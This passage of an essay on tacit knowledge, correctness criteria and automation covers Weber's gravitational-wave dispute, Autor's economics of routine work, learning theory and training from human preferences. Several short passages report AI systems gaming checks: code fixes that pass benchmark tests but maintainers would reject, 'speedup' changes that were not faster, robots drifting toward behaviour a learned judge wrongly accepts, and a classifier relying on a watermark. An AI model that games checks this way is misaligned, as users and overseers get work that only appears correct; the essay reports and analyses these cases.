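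The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. Weber's critics had fed pulses of known size into their detectors to show that the detectors responded. They had analysed their data by his method as well as their own and still found nothing. They had also found a programming error in his analysis. And he had reported simultaneous signals at his detector and one in Rochester, although the two records were about four hours apart because of a confusion over time zones. According to Kennefick's *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2018), Franklin thought that Weber's remaining supporters were behaving irrationally, whereas Collins held that physicists can always keep such a debate open and that the leading group has to close it by reaching a consensus.

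Collins answered that the test pulses break the circle only for someone who already accepts that gravitational waves affect a detector as the pulses do. That is a fair reply about the pulses, but it doesn't apply to the time-zone error. Two records made four hours apart can't show a simultaneous signal, whatever gravitational waves are like. So the physicists had part of a criterion, which was enough to discredit some of Weber's results but not to show that a detector that registered nothing was a good one.

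Outside help came in 1974, when Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a star that sends out regular radio pulses, orbiting a companion. Measurements over the following years showed the orbit shrinking at the rate that Einstein's formula for gravitational waves predicts. But even this evidence relied on the formula, and Kennefick describes how theorists argued until the mid-1980s over whether it applied to such stars. He calls their predicament the "theoreticians' regress", and suspects that the discovery at first intensified the dispute more than it settled it.

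In 2015 LIGO, a much more sensitive instrument, registered waves from two merging black holes. Physicists recognised the signal partly by comparing it with the theory's predictions, and the philosopher Jamee Elder has examined the risk of circularity this creates and how astronomers reduce it, according to Yetman's *Annotated bibliography* (2023).

None of Weber's contemporaries had the full criterion, even unspoken, so this is not exactly a case of tacit knowledge like that of a baker who knows a good loaf on sight. For someone trying to write a specification, though, the effect is much the same.

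| | People can state the criterion | People cannot state the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state the procedure** | Long division: the school method is in textbooks, and a = b × q + r, with r at least 0 and less than b, checks the answer | Making bread by machine: the steps are in the machine's program, but how far a loaf may fall short is a matter of judgement |
| **People cannot state the procedure** | Balancing a bicycle, or building a TEA laser in 1971: the know-how is tacit, but success is easy to define | Recognising Anna in a photograph: her friends can say neither how they do it nor which grids of numbers show her |

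A verifier only works for tasks in the left-hand column. Tasks can move between cells. For example, engineers now know why the laser's lead has to be short, and physicists have a much better idea of what a good gravitational-wave detector should register.

Anna's photograph differs from the other examples because the task is itself a judgement, so the same unstated knowledge is missing from both the instructions for doing it and the criterion for checking it. For a single picture, the photographer may remember who was standing in front of the camera, which settles whether "yes" was right without anyone analysing the face. Someone could check a program on thousands of photographs this way, but that would not provide the condition a proof needs, which must apply to the numbers that encode a picture and cover pictures nobody has taken yet.

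### Can AI learn whatever people can check?

Checking answers one at a time is enough for a good deal of machine learning. In 2025 two AI researchers argued that this kind of checking now largely determines which tasks AI will take over. One of them, Jason Wei, proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He counts a task as easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results track quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

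Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* makes a similar claim about software. Programmers writing code by hand could automate what they could specify, but machine learning lets them automate what they can verify. This is because a system can practise a task by reinforcement learning if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for good ones. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI has advanced fastest in areas such as mathematics and programming.

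Karpathy's "specify" refers to the procedure, whereas a formal specification states the criterion and so falls on the "verify" side of his contrast. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses "specification" in Karpathy's sense and argues that people can safely use a system without understanding how it works if they can check what it produces, as they can with mathematical proofs. In these terms, Wei and Karpathy claim that machines can now do the tasks in the table's lower-left cell.

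People can sometimes check a result without a written criterion, however. Wei's examples include a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which, he says, any layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson is using judgement, and won't notice a security hole. A written criterion can also be hard to apply. Wei mentions a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli. "People who follow it live longer" is a clear criterion, but checking it would take years.

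How hard something is to check also depends on what methods people have found. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) wrongly says that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut, unlike checking a finished Sudoku grid, which is far quicker than solving it. Freivalds's method checks whether A × B = C by picking a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one such check takes about three million multiplications, while the ordinary method of multiplying takes a billion. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so the chance of it passing 20 independent tries is below one in a million. Wei makes the related point that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or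 a set of tests.

The law has some support, since AI systems have now solved many benchmarks. But Wei remarks that benchmarks which are hard to check rarely become popular, so there are few recorded failures on such tasks to test the comparison. Easy checking is also not enough on its own. Anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives no hint of a better one, so there is little to learn from practice. Wei's fifth condition, that solutions can be ranked, excludes this case. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point that knowing whether an output is correct does not tell you what the correct output is.

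*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to apply the idea to the whole economy. It uses language models to score 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. Power plant operators scored high, while musicians and chief executives scored low. These results can't confirm Wei's law, because ease of verification is one of the eight things the models scored, and nobody has yet compared the scores with actual automation. But verification was among the lowest-scoring of the eight, which suggests that much work lacks an easy check.

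*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It uses more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged language models' answers to text-based tasks from their own line of work. Overall, the workers thought a manager would accept 60 per cent of the answers without edits. The figure was 55.6 per cent in computing and mathematics and 61.5 per cent in community and social service, although computing and mathematics should have been well ahead if AI were best where checking is easiest. The computing tasks were longer, at about 20 hours of human work on average against 11, but by the study's estimate, length explains less than two points of the six-point gap. Newer models had also improved by similar amounts in most fields.

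This counts against the claim that AI progress is proportional to verifiability, though less than it first appears. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words of text, so they could not use the main advantage of checkable tasks, which is that a model can run its code and correct it. The workers may also have found faults more easily in a program than in advice to a client. The study still shows that models can do a lot of work to people's satisfaction when nobody has written down what would satisfy them. Karpathy allows for this, saying that such abilities must come from imitation or from what a model happens to generalise.

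Programming shows how far a check can differ from the criterion it stands for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concerns a benchmark in which AI systems fix real faults in public software and automatic tests decide whether the fixes work. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three such projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, so passing was only part of what they wanted. METR doesn't present this as a basic limit on what AI can do, because the systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments.

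A change can win the maintainers' approval without meeting the true criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 AI-written changes that maintainers had accepted because they were supposed to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. This criterion was as easy to state as any in this section, and timing the code would have shown whether the changes met it. The tests that came with the changes were little help, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code.

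The same problem arises when robots learn bodily skills. A sensor can measure whether a bicycle has fallen over, but it is harder to say in numbers whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly, so a developer may train another model to judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots, recommends testing such a judge before trusting it. One test is to search for bad performances that the judge accepts, because a robot trained to score well with the judge will drift towards them. According to the survey, nobody in robotics has yet run that search against a learned judge.

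## What did economists make of the paradox?

Economists used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers took over some kinds of work before others. By the end of the twentieth century, computers could run a whole company's payroll but could not clear a table, which people find easier. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed that a computer could take over a task if a programmer could spell out the steps.

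### Routine tasks

Autor and colleagues treated a job as a bundle of tasks, such as moving an object or doing a calculation, and asked which of these a computer could do. They started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Modern computers are far faster, but they still follow stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency.

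A task is therefore "routine", in their sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not people find it dull or easy. Keeping a company's books is routine, while driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were nonroutine in 2003, although most adults do both without much thought. They quoted Polanyi's passage about the driver when discussing these nonroutine tasks.

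Their model of the economy fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β.

Here Q is output, L_R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, L_N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. The formula adds L_R and C because a firm can freely swap clerks for computers. It multiplies the sum by a term for nonroutine work because each kind of work makes the other more productive. A lawyer, for instance, does better research when old cases are easy to search.

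Suppose β is ½ and the price of computing halves. Pay for a given amount of routine work also halves, since no firm will pay a clerk more than the machine costs, and pay for nonroutine work doubles. Some clerks will then move to nonroutine work. The actual price of computing fell much further. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand.

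To test the model, they combined census data for 1960 to 1998 with a US government dictionary that rates what each occupation demands. After only small shifts in the 1960s, routine work declined from the 1970s on, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could account for about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

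They defined routine work by its procedure, but measured routine office work by the dictionary's rating of how far a job requires people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards. This rating concerns the result, so it is closer to a measure of whether the job has a correctness criterion. They measured routine manual work by finger dexterity, which Polanyi would have called tacit. Their figures therefore show that computers replaced work with fixed standards, which often, but not always, has a written procedure too.

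The definition also makes it easy to miss that a program can do a task by a different procedure from the one people use. Autor wrote in 2014 that a programmer must fully understand the steps of a task and then make the machine simulate them. That is true of payroll, but the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second, as no grandmaster does. Its designers could not write down how a grandmaster sees a good move, and they did not need to, because the rules of chess define winning. The 2003 paper partly allows for this in a footnote about cash machines, which replaced much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

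### Why the middle shrank

Nonroutine work is of two kinds. Managers, engineers and lawyers solve problems and persuade people, while cleaners, cooks and care workers have to see, move and adapt to whatever is in front of them. These two groups are at opposite ends of the pay scale, and jobs that follow rules, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work, are mostly in the middle. If computers take over routine work, employment should grow at both ends and shrink in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

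Autor found this pattern in the United States, where sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-paid jobs also fell in all 16 European Union countries for which he gave figures. He described polarisation as a manifestation of Polanyi's paradox, because the jobs that survived were those whose rules nobody could state.

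Roboticists already had a similar idea in Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning is easy to program into computers while a toddler's perception and movement are hard. Autor preferred Polanyi's remark because he thought it also explains why reasoning is easy to program. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit tools, so programmers could copy the rules into a machine. Sight and balance evolved without anyone writing down their rules.

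The paradox explains which tasks computers took over better than it explains what happened to pay. Autor argued that computers make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as an excavator does the work of a builder who can drive it. But many people can clean or serve food, so growth in these jobs need not raise wages. After 2000, growth in the best-paid occupations also slowed, which this explanation alone did not predict. Autor listed trade, weaker unions and the falling value of the minimum wage among the other causes. Some economists, including Lawrence Mishel and his colleagues, disputed both the pattern and its importance for inequality.

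### Changing the setting

Autor saw two ways for engineers to automate a task whose rules they do not know. One is to simplify the setting until explicit rules suffice, which he called environmental control. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had already observed in 1960 that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility.

Robots fit windscreens on a car assembly line, for instance, but people replace broken ones, because each replacement is slightly different. Roads are a much older example, since cars can't cross most natural ground until people level and pave it. Autor cites an estimate that roads, car parks and other sealed surfaces cover 43,000 square miles of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, about the area of Ohio.

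His fullest example is the warehouse system of Kiva, a company that Amazon bought in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse, workers run between the shelves, recognise the goods, grasp them and pack them. Kiva put the goods on movable racks. A robot drives under a rack, lifts it and carries it across a flat floor to a worker, and a laser pointer shows the worker which item to take. The robots do the routine work of moving racks, while the workers handle every object. This made both the procedure to be automated and its correctness criterion simpler. "Rack 40 is at station 6" is easy to write as a formula, but the criterion for the workers' part, "the right goods, packed so that they won't break", is not.

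Autor thought that Google's self-driving car relied on the same approach, and he compared it to a train on invisible tracks. The car checked its sensor readings against detailed maps that engineers had corrected by hand, showing the exact position of every lane, sign and signal. It could brake for a pedestrian, but it signalled for its human operator to take over if it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic where the map had a traffic light.

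That was a fair description in 2014, but machines now drive paying passengers through city traffic, a task that was the standard example of nonroutine work in 2003. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Waymo still prepares detailed maps, operates only in areas it has chosen, and keeps staff who advise the cars remotely. When a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the road while their requests for confirmation piled up with those staff. So Autor was right about how the car worked, but he seems to have underestimated how much a company could do with maps, learned perception and occasional human help.

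### The chair

The other way around the paradox is machine learning, in which a program infers the rule from examples. Autor illustrated the problem with chairs. An engineer might start with the rule that a chair has legs, arms, a seat and a back. But some chairs have no arms, and others have no back or no legs. If the engineer makes those features optional, the rule also counts tables as chairs. A school-age child avoids both mistakes, but nobody can say what the child knows that the rule is missing.

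In machine learning, people label many pictures, and a program works out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely, then applies the result to new pictures. This mattered to Autor because the engineer no longer has to write a rule or have a theory of what makes something a chair.

In 2014 Autor thought the results of machine learning were occasionally uncannily accurate, usually mediocre, and sometimes baffling. Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". A Google project had used 16,000 processors to find cats in YouTube videos, but one of its published cat images looked to him more like a pair of coffee cups. Some researchers told him that more data and computing power would close the gap with people. Others suspected that machine learning would only be right on average and would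 miss the exceptions that matter most.

Autor gave the sceptics an argument about chairs. An object is a chair because somebody made it for sitting on, and he doubted that a program could infer this purpose from pictures, however many it had. A traffic cone looks a bit like a chair, but a person who thinks about the human body knows that it would make a bad seat.

Test results were already weakening his argument. In the field's main yearly contest, where a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, the lowest error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to under 4 per cent in 2015. Karpathy took the test himself after practising for it and got about 5 per cent wrong.

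The worry about exceptions lasted longer. In 2019 a group led from MIT published ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs by paid online workers of household objects in awkward positions, including chairs lying on their backs. Leading programs lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on it. Two years later OpenAI reported on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP got 72 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures right, against 33 per cent for an older network that had matched it on ordinary photographs. Models that combine pictures and text can now also explain why nobody would want to sit on a traffic cone. Captions and other writing seem to carry much of the information about what an object is for, which pictures alone may not.

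The legal philosopher John Danaher criticised Autor's doubts in a 2015 article on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He thought it unwise to infer lasting limits from what machines could do at the time, and he pointed out that a machine need not work like a person to replace one. Drones that spray paint, for example, could replace a house painter without using a brush. His best point was that Autor treated environmental control and machine learning as separate routes, though engineers could simplify a setting and then use data from it to train the machine, which is roughly what happened with the driverless taxis.

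Machine learning did not give anyone a written rule for recognizing chairs. In a footnote, Autor called it "a lovely irony" that the learning programs cannot tell their programmers why they do what they do either. This hardly matters to an employer who wants photographs of furniture sorted. But although learning has removed the need for written instructions on how to sort them, someone who has to prove that the sorting is right still needs written criteria for correctness.

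### Autor's second thoughts

Ten years after his paper on Polanyi, Autor (2024) no longer doubted that machines could acquire tacit knowledge. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* argued that AI had reversed the strengths and weaknesses of earlier computers, which followed rules faultlessly but could not do anything that depended on tacit knowledge. AI is "remarkably effective" at acquiring tacit knowledge but unreliable with facts, numbers and rules. Autor compared the older programs to a classical performer who plays the notes on the page and AI to a jazz musician.

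He drew a hopeful conclusion about work from this. He argued that high pay comes from scarce expertise. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because most controllers could work as crossing guards but few crossing guards could work as controllers. If AI can offer expert judgement as advice, then nurses, paralegals and others with some basic training could make decisions that doctors and lawyers now make. He presented this as something people could bring about and said it was not a forecast.

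Autor's claim about tacit knowledge has held up better than his claim about rules. AI has since advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, the fields richest in rules, partly because, as Karpathy argued, a machine can check the results there. Autor's contrast described the generation of systems available in early 2024.

In 2025 David Autor and Neil Thompson revised the economics in a paper called *Expertise*. In the 2003 model, the effect of automation depends on whether a machine can do a task. In the new one, it also depends on whether the automated tasks were the expert part of the job. When automation removed the simpler tasks from an occupation, wages rose and employment fell, because fewer people could do the remaining work. When it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. This explains why computers often raised pay in occupations full of routine work, which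 had puzzled economists. Knowing which tasks have written rules is therefore not enough to tell who gains from automation.

### Learning what people could have said

In 2021 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that researchers relied too heavily on learning from examples. He thought the method made sense for recognising faces and voices, because people can't explain how they do it. But developers had begun to use it even where people have explicit knowledge and willingly share it, a trend he called "Polanyi's revenge". He had heard of companies that turned their standard operating procedures into training data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on learning by watching.

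He also cited a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. This example is weaker than it looks because the researchers generated the examples by scrambling a solved cube, so they used the rules and the criterion for a solved cube from the start. The system learned which moves solve the cube quickly. It solved every test case, and anyone can check its answers by looking at the cube.

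The company procedures are a more serious case, because there the written rule is also the criterion. Suppose a shop requires a manager's signature on refunds above £200, and staff ignored this in two per cent of past cases. A system that learns from the records cannot tell the breaches from approved exceptions. It may learn something close to the rule, but the shop already had the exact rule in writing, and a verifier could have used it. Kambhampati traced several AI safety problems to this habit of learning from data instead of using explicit rules. In one of his examples, surgeons' ink marks beside a harmless mole could mislead an approved system for detecting skin cancer.

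He admitted that nobody had a fully principled way to combine stated knowledge with learning. Since he wrote, developers have made it normal to give language models instructions in plain words. These instructions influence what a model does but don't guarantee it, so a written rule kept in reserve is still useful.

### When writing costs more than it earns

Economists had meanwhile been arguing about a simpler reason why knowledge stays unwritten. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argued that the notion of tacit knowledge had become "unproductively amorphous" and hid more than it made clear (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*). They held that people could write down much of what others call tacit, and that whether they do depends on what it costs and what it earns. Sometimes a group has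 already written its knowledge down in a text that its members know so well they no longer open it, and an outsider mistakes that knowledge for something nobody can say.

Suppose an experienced mechanic needs 10 hours to teach a newcomer to repair a certain machine. A good manual would take 100 hours to write and would cut the teaching to 2 hours. It would save 8 hours per newcomer, so thirteen newcomers would have to use it to recover the time spent writing it. A workshop that hires three mechanics in ten years will leave the knowledge in people's heads, while a manufacturer with a thousand dealers will write the same knowledge down.

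Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that this view fails to distinguish knowledge about the world from skill. The chick sexers' diagrams, for example, state what to look for, but a beginner who has studied them still needs weeks of practice. They also argued that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something, and that most useful knowledge mixes codified and tacit elements. They denied that writing knowledge down is always progress. A firm's manual can let a rival copy its methods, and hospital staff may follow a checklist that has gone out of date.

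Kimble adds a problem raised by the management scholar Paul Duguid. A message needs a codebook to explain it. Either the codebook explains itself, which is circular, or it needs another codebook, and so on without end. Collins had made much the same point about rules.

The distinction between knowledge and skill does little harm to a correctness criterion, because, as the bicycle formula showed, a criterion does not have to teach a skill. The objection that writing knowledge down loses some of it is more serious, because the proof will not cover any condition the baker knows but the criterion omits.

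*The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides the cost of codification into building models, creating a language and writing messages. Writing a formal specification involves the same steps. Someone has to describe the relevant part of the world and define the terms before anyone can write the formula for a particular program. The first two steps can take most of the work, but others can then reuse the results. Once a shared library defines how to count the occurrences of a number in a list, the missing condition for sorting takes one line. The bicycle equations took specialists years, but anyone who wants to prove something about a bicycle can now start from them.

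This suggests that people will have paid for a written criterion where many users rely on the same program, mistakes are costly, and what counts as right stays the same for a long time. A script that somebody runs once to rename holiday photographs will not have one. So the lack of a written criterion is weak evidence that nobody could write it. The evidence is stronger when the stakes are high, people have spent heavily on the problem, and the criterion is still missing.

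Steinmueller notes in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the technologies of codification improve, which moves the boundary between what is tacit and what people can write down. Language models have now made the last step much less work, since they can turn an English sentence into a draft formula in seconds. They help less with checking whether the formula matches what people wanted, and that work grows with the number of drafts.

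Cost can't fully explain why some knowledge stays unwritten. If all unwritten knowledge counts as too expensive to write down, no case could disprove the explanation. Collins's loaf is a useful test case. A bakery can pay to have tolerances written for today's bread, and pay again when tastes change, but it can't buy a standard for the bread people will like in twenty years, because those tastes haven't formed yet.

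## How does machine learning pick up a skill that nobody can describe?

Anna's friends can't write down what her face looks like, but they can label photographs "Anna" or "not Anna". A learning program needs only these labels from them. It uses the labels to search a very large set of possible rules for sorting pictures and find one that gives the same answers.

Apprentices have always learned partly by being told whether they got something right. Cheng compares the training of a language model to a traditional Chinese apprenticeship, in which the master says "wrong" or "yes, that's the feeling" and the apprentice adjusts. During training, a program measures how far its answer is from the right one, changes its internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times. A master can also demonstrate and explain, but an apprentice can learn a great deal from the verdicts alone.

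### How many verdicts are enough?

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of this kind of learning in a 1984 paper that treated learning as gaining knowledge without explicit programming. One of the theory's simplest results gives a number of examples that is always enough to learn from.

Suppose the learner chooses from a class H of |H| candidate rules, one of which is perfect: it agrees with Anna's friends on every photograph. The learner sees photographs drawn at random from some source, each with the friends' verdict, and throws out every rule that disagrees with a verdict. It never throws out the perfect rule, but it may also keep a bad rule by chance.

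Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the photographs from this source. The chance that it gets one random photograph right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets m of them right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is less than |H| × e^(−εm). That is no more than a small number δ if

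m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With that many examples, the learner can pick any surviving rule and be at least 1 − δ confident that it is wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new photographs.

With 2^1000 candidate rules, as many as there are strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, ln|H| is about 693. An error rate of 1 per cent makes ε 0.01, and 99.9 per cent confidence makes δ 0.001, so ln(1/δ) is about 7. Then m is 700 divided by 0.01, or about 70,000. That many verdicts are enough to find, with 99.9 per cent confidence, a rule that is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, even though the number of candidates has 302 digits.

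This works because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 69 examples, and making the chance of failure a thousand times smaller adds 691. Higher accuracy takes more examples, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent requires 700,000.

The guarantee limits only the average error rate. If Anna has a twin who appears in one photograph out of 200, a rule that always mistakes the twin for Anna but is otherwise right has an error rate of only 0.5 per cent, so it can pass. The guarantee also covers only photographs from the same source, so if the friends sorted holiday pictures, it does not extend to passport photographs or security camera images.

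A learner can do well on its tests without learning the intended skill. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that appeared on the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so nobody had noticed.

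The calculation also assumes that the class contains a perfect rule. Without that assumption, a similar argument requires about 3.5 million examples to ensure that every rule's score on the examples is within one percentage point of its true error rate. The bound also gives no method for finding a surviving rule, and no computer could try all 2^1000 rules one by one.

Neural networks search by gradually adjusting their numbers, and they learn from far fewer examples than this bound requires. The program that won the main photograph-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers. If each takes 32 bits, the bound requires about 9 billion pictures for an error rate of 15 per cent. After training on 1.2 million pictures, the program came close to that rate when allowed five guesses per picture. Researchers still disagree about why networks need so many fewer examples than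 such bounds require.

Throughout the argument, "error" means disagreement with Anna's friends. The learner never needs their reasons, so it doesn't matter whether they could give any. The learner also copies their mistakes, because the theory has no other standard of what is right.

### Judging which of two is better

Judging attempts only as right or wrong is too crude for some skills. A robot's early attempts at a backflip are all wrong, so that judgment gives it nothing to learn from, but a person watching can easily say which of two attempts was better.

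Christiano, Leike and colleagues turned such comparisons into a training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward. They pointed out that it is unclear how anyone would write one for scrambling an egg from a robot's sensor readings, so they trained a second program to supply the reward.

As the robot practises, the system shows a person pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits these choices, while the robot practises to raise its score. The reward model's scores stand in for a criterion that nobody has written.

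To fit the scores, they assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the total score of a clip. If the scores are equal, the probability is a half. If A scores one point more, it is 73 per cent, and with three points more it is 95 per cent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, turning a difference in points into a chance of winning. They also allowed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make slips even when the answer is obvious.

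In one well-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. Making those choices took less than an hour. Each choice carries about one bit of information, so all 900 contained about as much as 110 characters of plain text. The robot learned the rest by practising in a physics simulation.

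The experiment had no independent measure of success. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and offered videos as evidence. Their other tests used tasks with a known reward formula, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons by a person gave results close to those of ordinary training with the formula. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge.

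The backflip could also be described by hand. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula, which produced a less elegant flip. In this case the comparisons saved time and gave a better result, but they didn't replace a criterion that nobody could write.

Researchers still use the method for movements that are hard to score. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies it to drones that perform stunts, where a hand-written reward agreed with people's choices only about 60 per cent of the time. Its largest use is in language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's comparisons, to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. Developers now often have another model make the comparisons, and some adjust the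 language model directly from the choices without building a separate reward model. New comparisons are usually needed throughout training, whether people or a model make them, to limit the system's drift towards bad behaviour that a reward model accepts.

In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) contrast systems trained on people's approval with systems trained on an exact test. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, is of the second kind. It learned from some 80 million formal statements, and a verifier decided whether each proof was valid. Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In both kinds of training, the verdicts come from outside the learner, which has to work out for itself how to earn good ones.

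### The habits of good support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents answered technical questions by text chat, and the assistant suggested replies during the chat that they could use, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, together with records of how each one turned out and whether the agent was a top performer.

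Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. A difficult new product would affect both groups, so it would not look like an effect of the assistant.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, from 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 per cent and a gain of 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled workers.

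We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their early evidence for this explanation "suggestive". They also found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during outages. This suggests that they learned from the assistant as well as copying its suggestions.

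The assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from finding pages faster, which doesn't require anyone's tacit knowledge. But the links don't easily explain why weaker agents came to write like stronger ones.

The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. An individual agent seldom meets one, but the assistant had learned from the conversations of thousands of agents, so it had seen enough examples. For very rare problems, even the assistant had too little data.

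As far as the study reports, nobody had to interview the best agents about their methods. Much of what the assistant passed on was probably what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and a patient supervisor could have written many of the habits down. The assistant could learn them without that work because they were visible in the conversation transcripts.

### Which of Collins's kinds have machines absorbed?

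A learner can pick up relational knowledge only if the data contain some trace of it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to the TEA laser to illustrate this. Successful builders kept the lead short enough by mounting a heavy capacitor upside down above the electrode, whereas anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally leave it on the bench. A model trained on the papers published at the time would presumably have suggested the bench too.

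Machines have learned much somatic knowledge, especially perceptual skills such as recognising faces and speech. Bodily movement is harder because written text and photographs contain little about forces and balance, so robots have to learn by practice or imitation. Cheng credits these two methods with the real breakthroughs in robotics.

The most disputed question is whether machines have absorbed collective knowledge, partly because Collins's own theory gives some reason to expect that they could. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) strengthen his point about blind people and colour, conjecturing that a person can fully understand a practice through its language alone. They cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. In 2007 they began testing blind people in question-and-answer games. They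 expected to find where the theory failed and were surprised when they didn't.

If conversation can carry that much understanding, a language model might acquire it too. Collins answers that people acquire it through immersion in a living group's conversation, while language models get mostly what the group has written down.

Collins and Thorne support this with a study of how physicists decide to ignore papers. Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard detectors could not work as physicists believed. One respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists recognised it as a fringe paper and decided not to follow it up. Their reasons included its style, an unfamiliar journal and author, and the way the papers in the journal cited one another.

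Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these judgements as tacit and say that physicists learn them through conversation in small groups of experts, which language models cannot join. They concede that a model might arrive at similar judgements from written sources. Several of the reasons also look easy to check, since a program with database access can find out whether an author has a record of accomplishment. But the list does not show how much weight each reason should carry. One physicist remarked that he knew the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and the list has no rule for when to take that risk.

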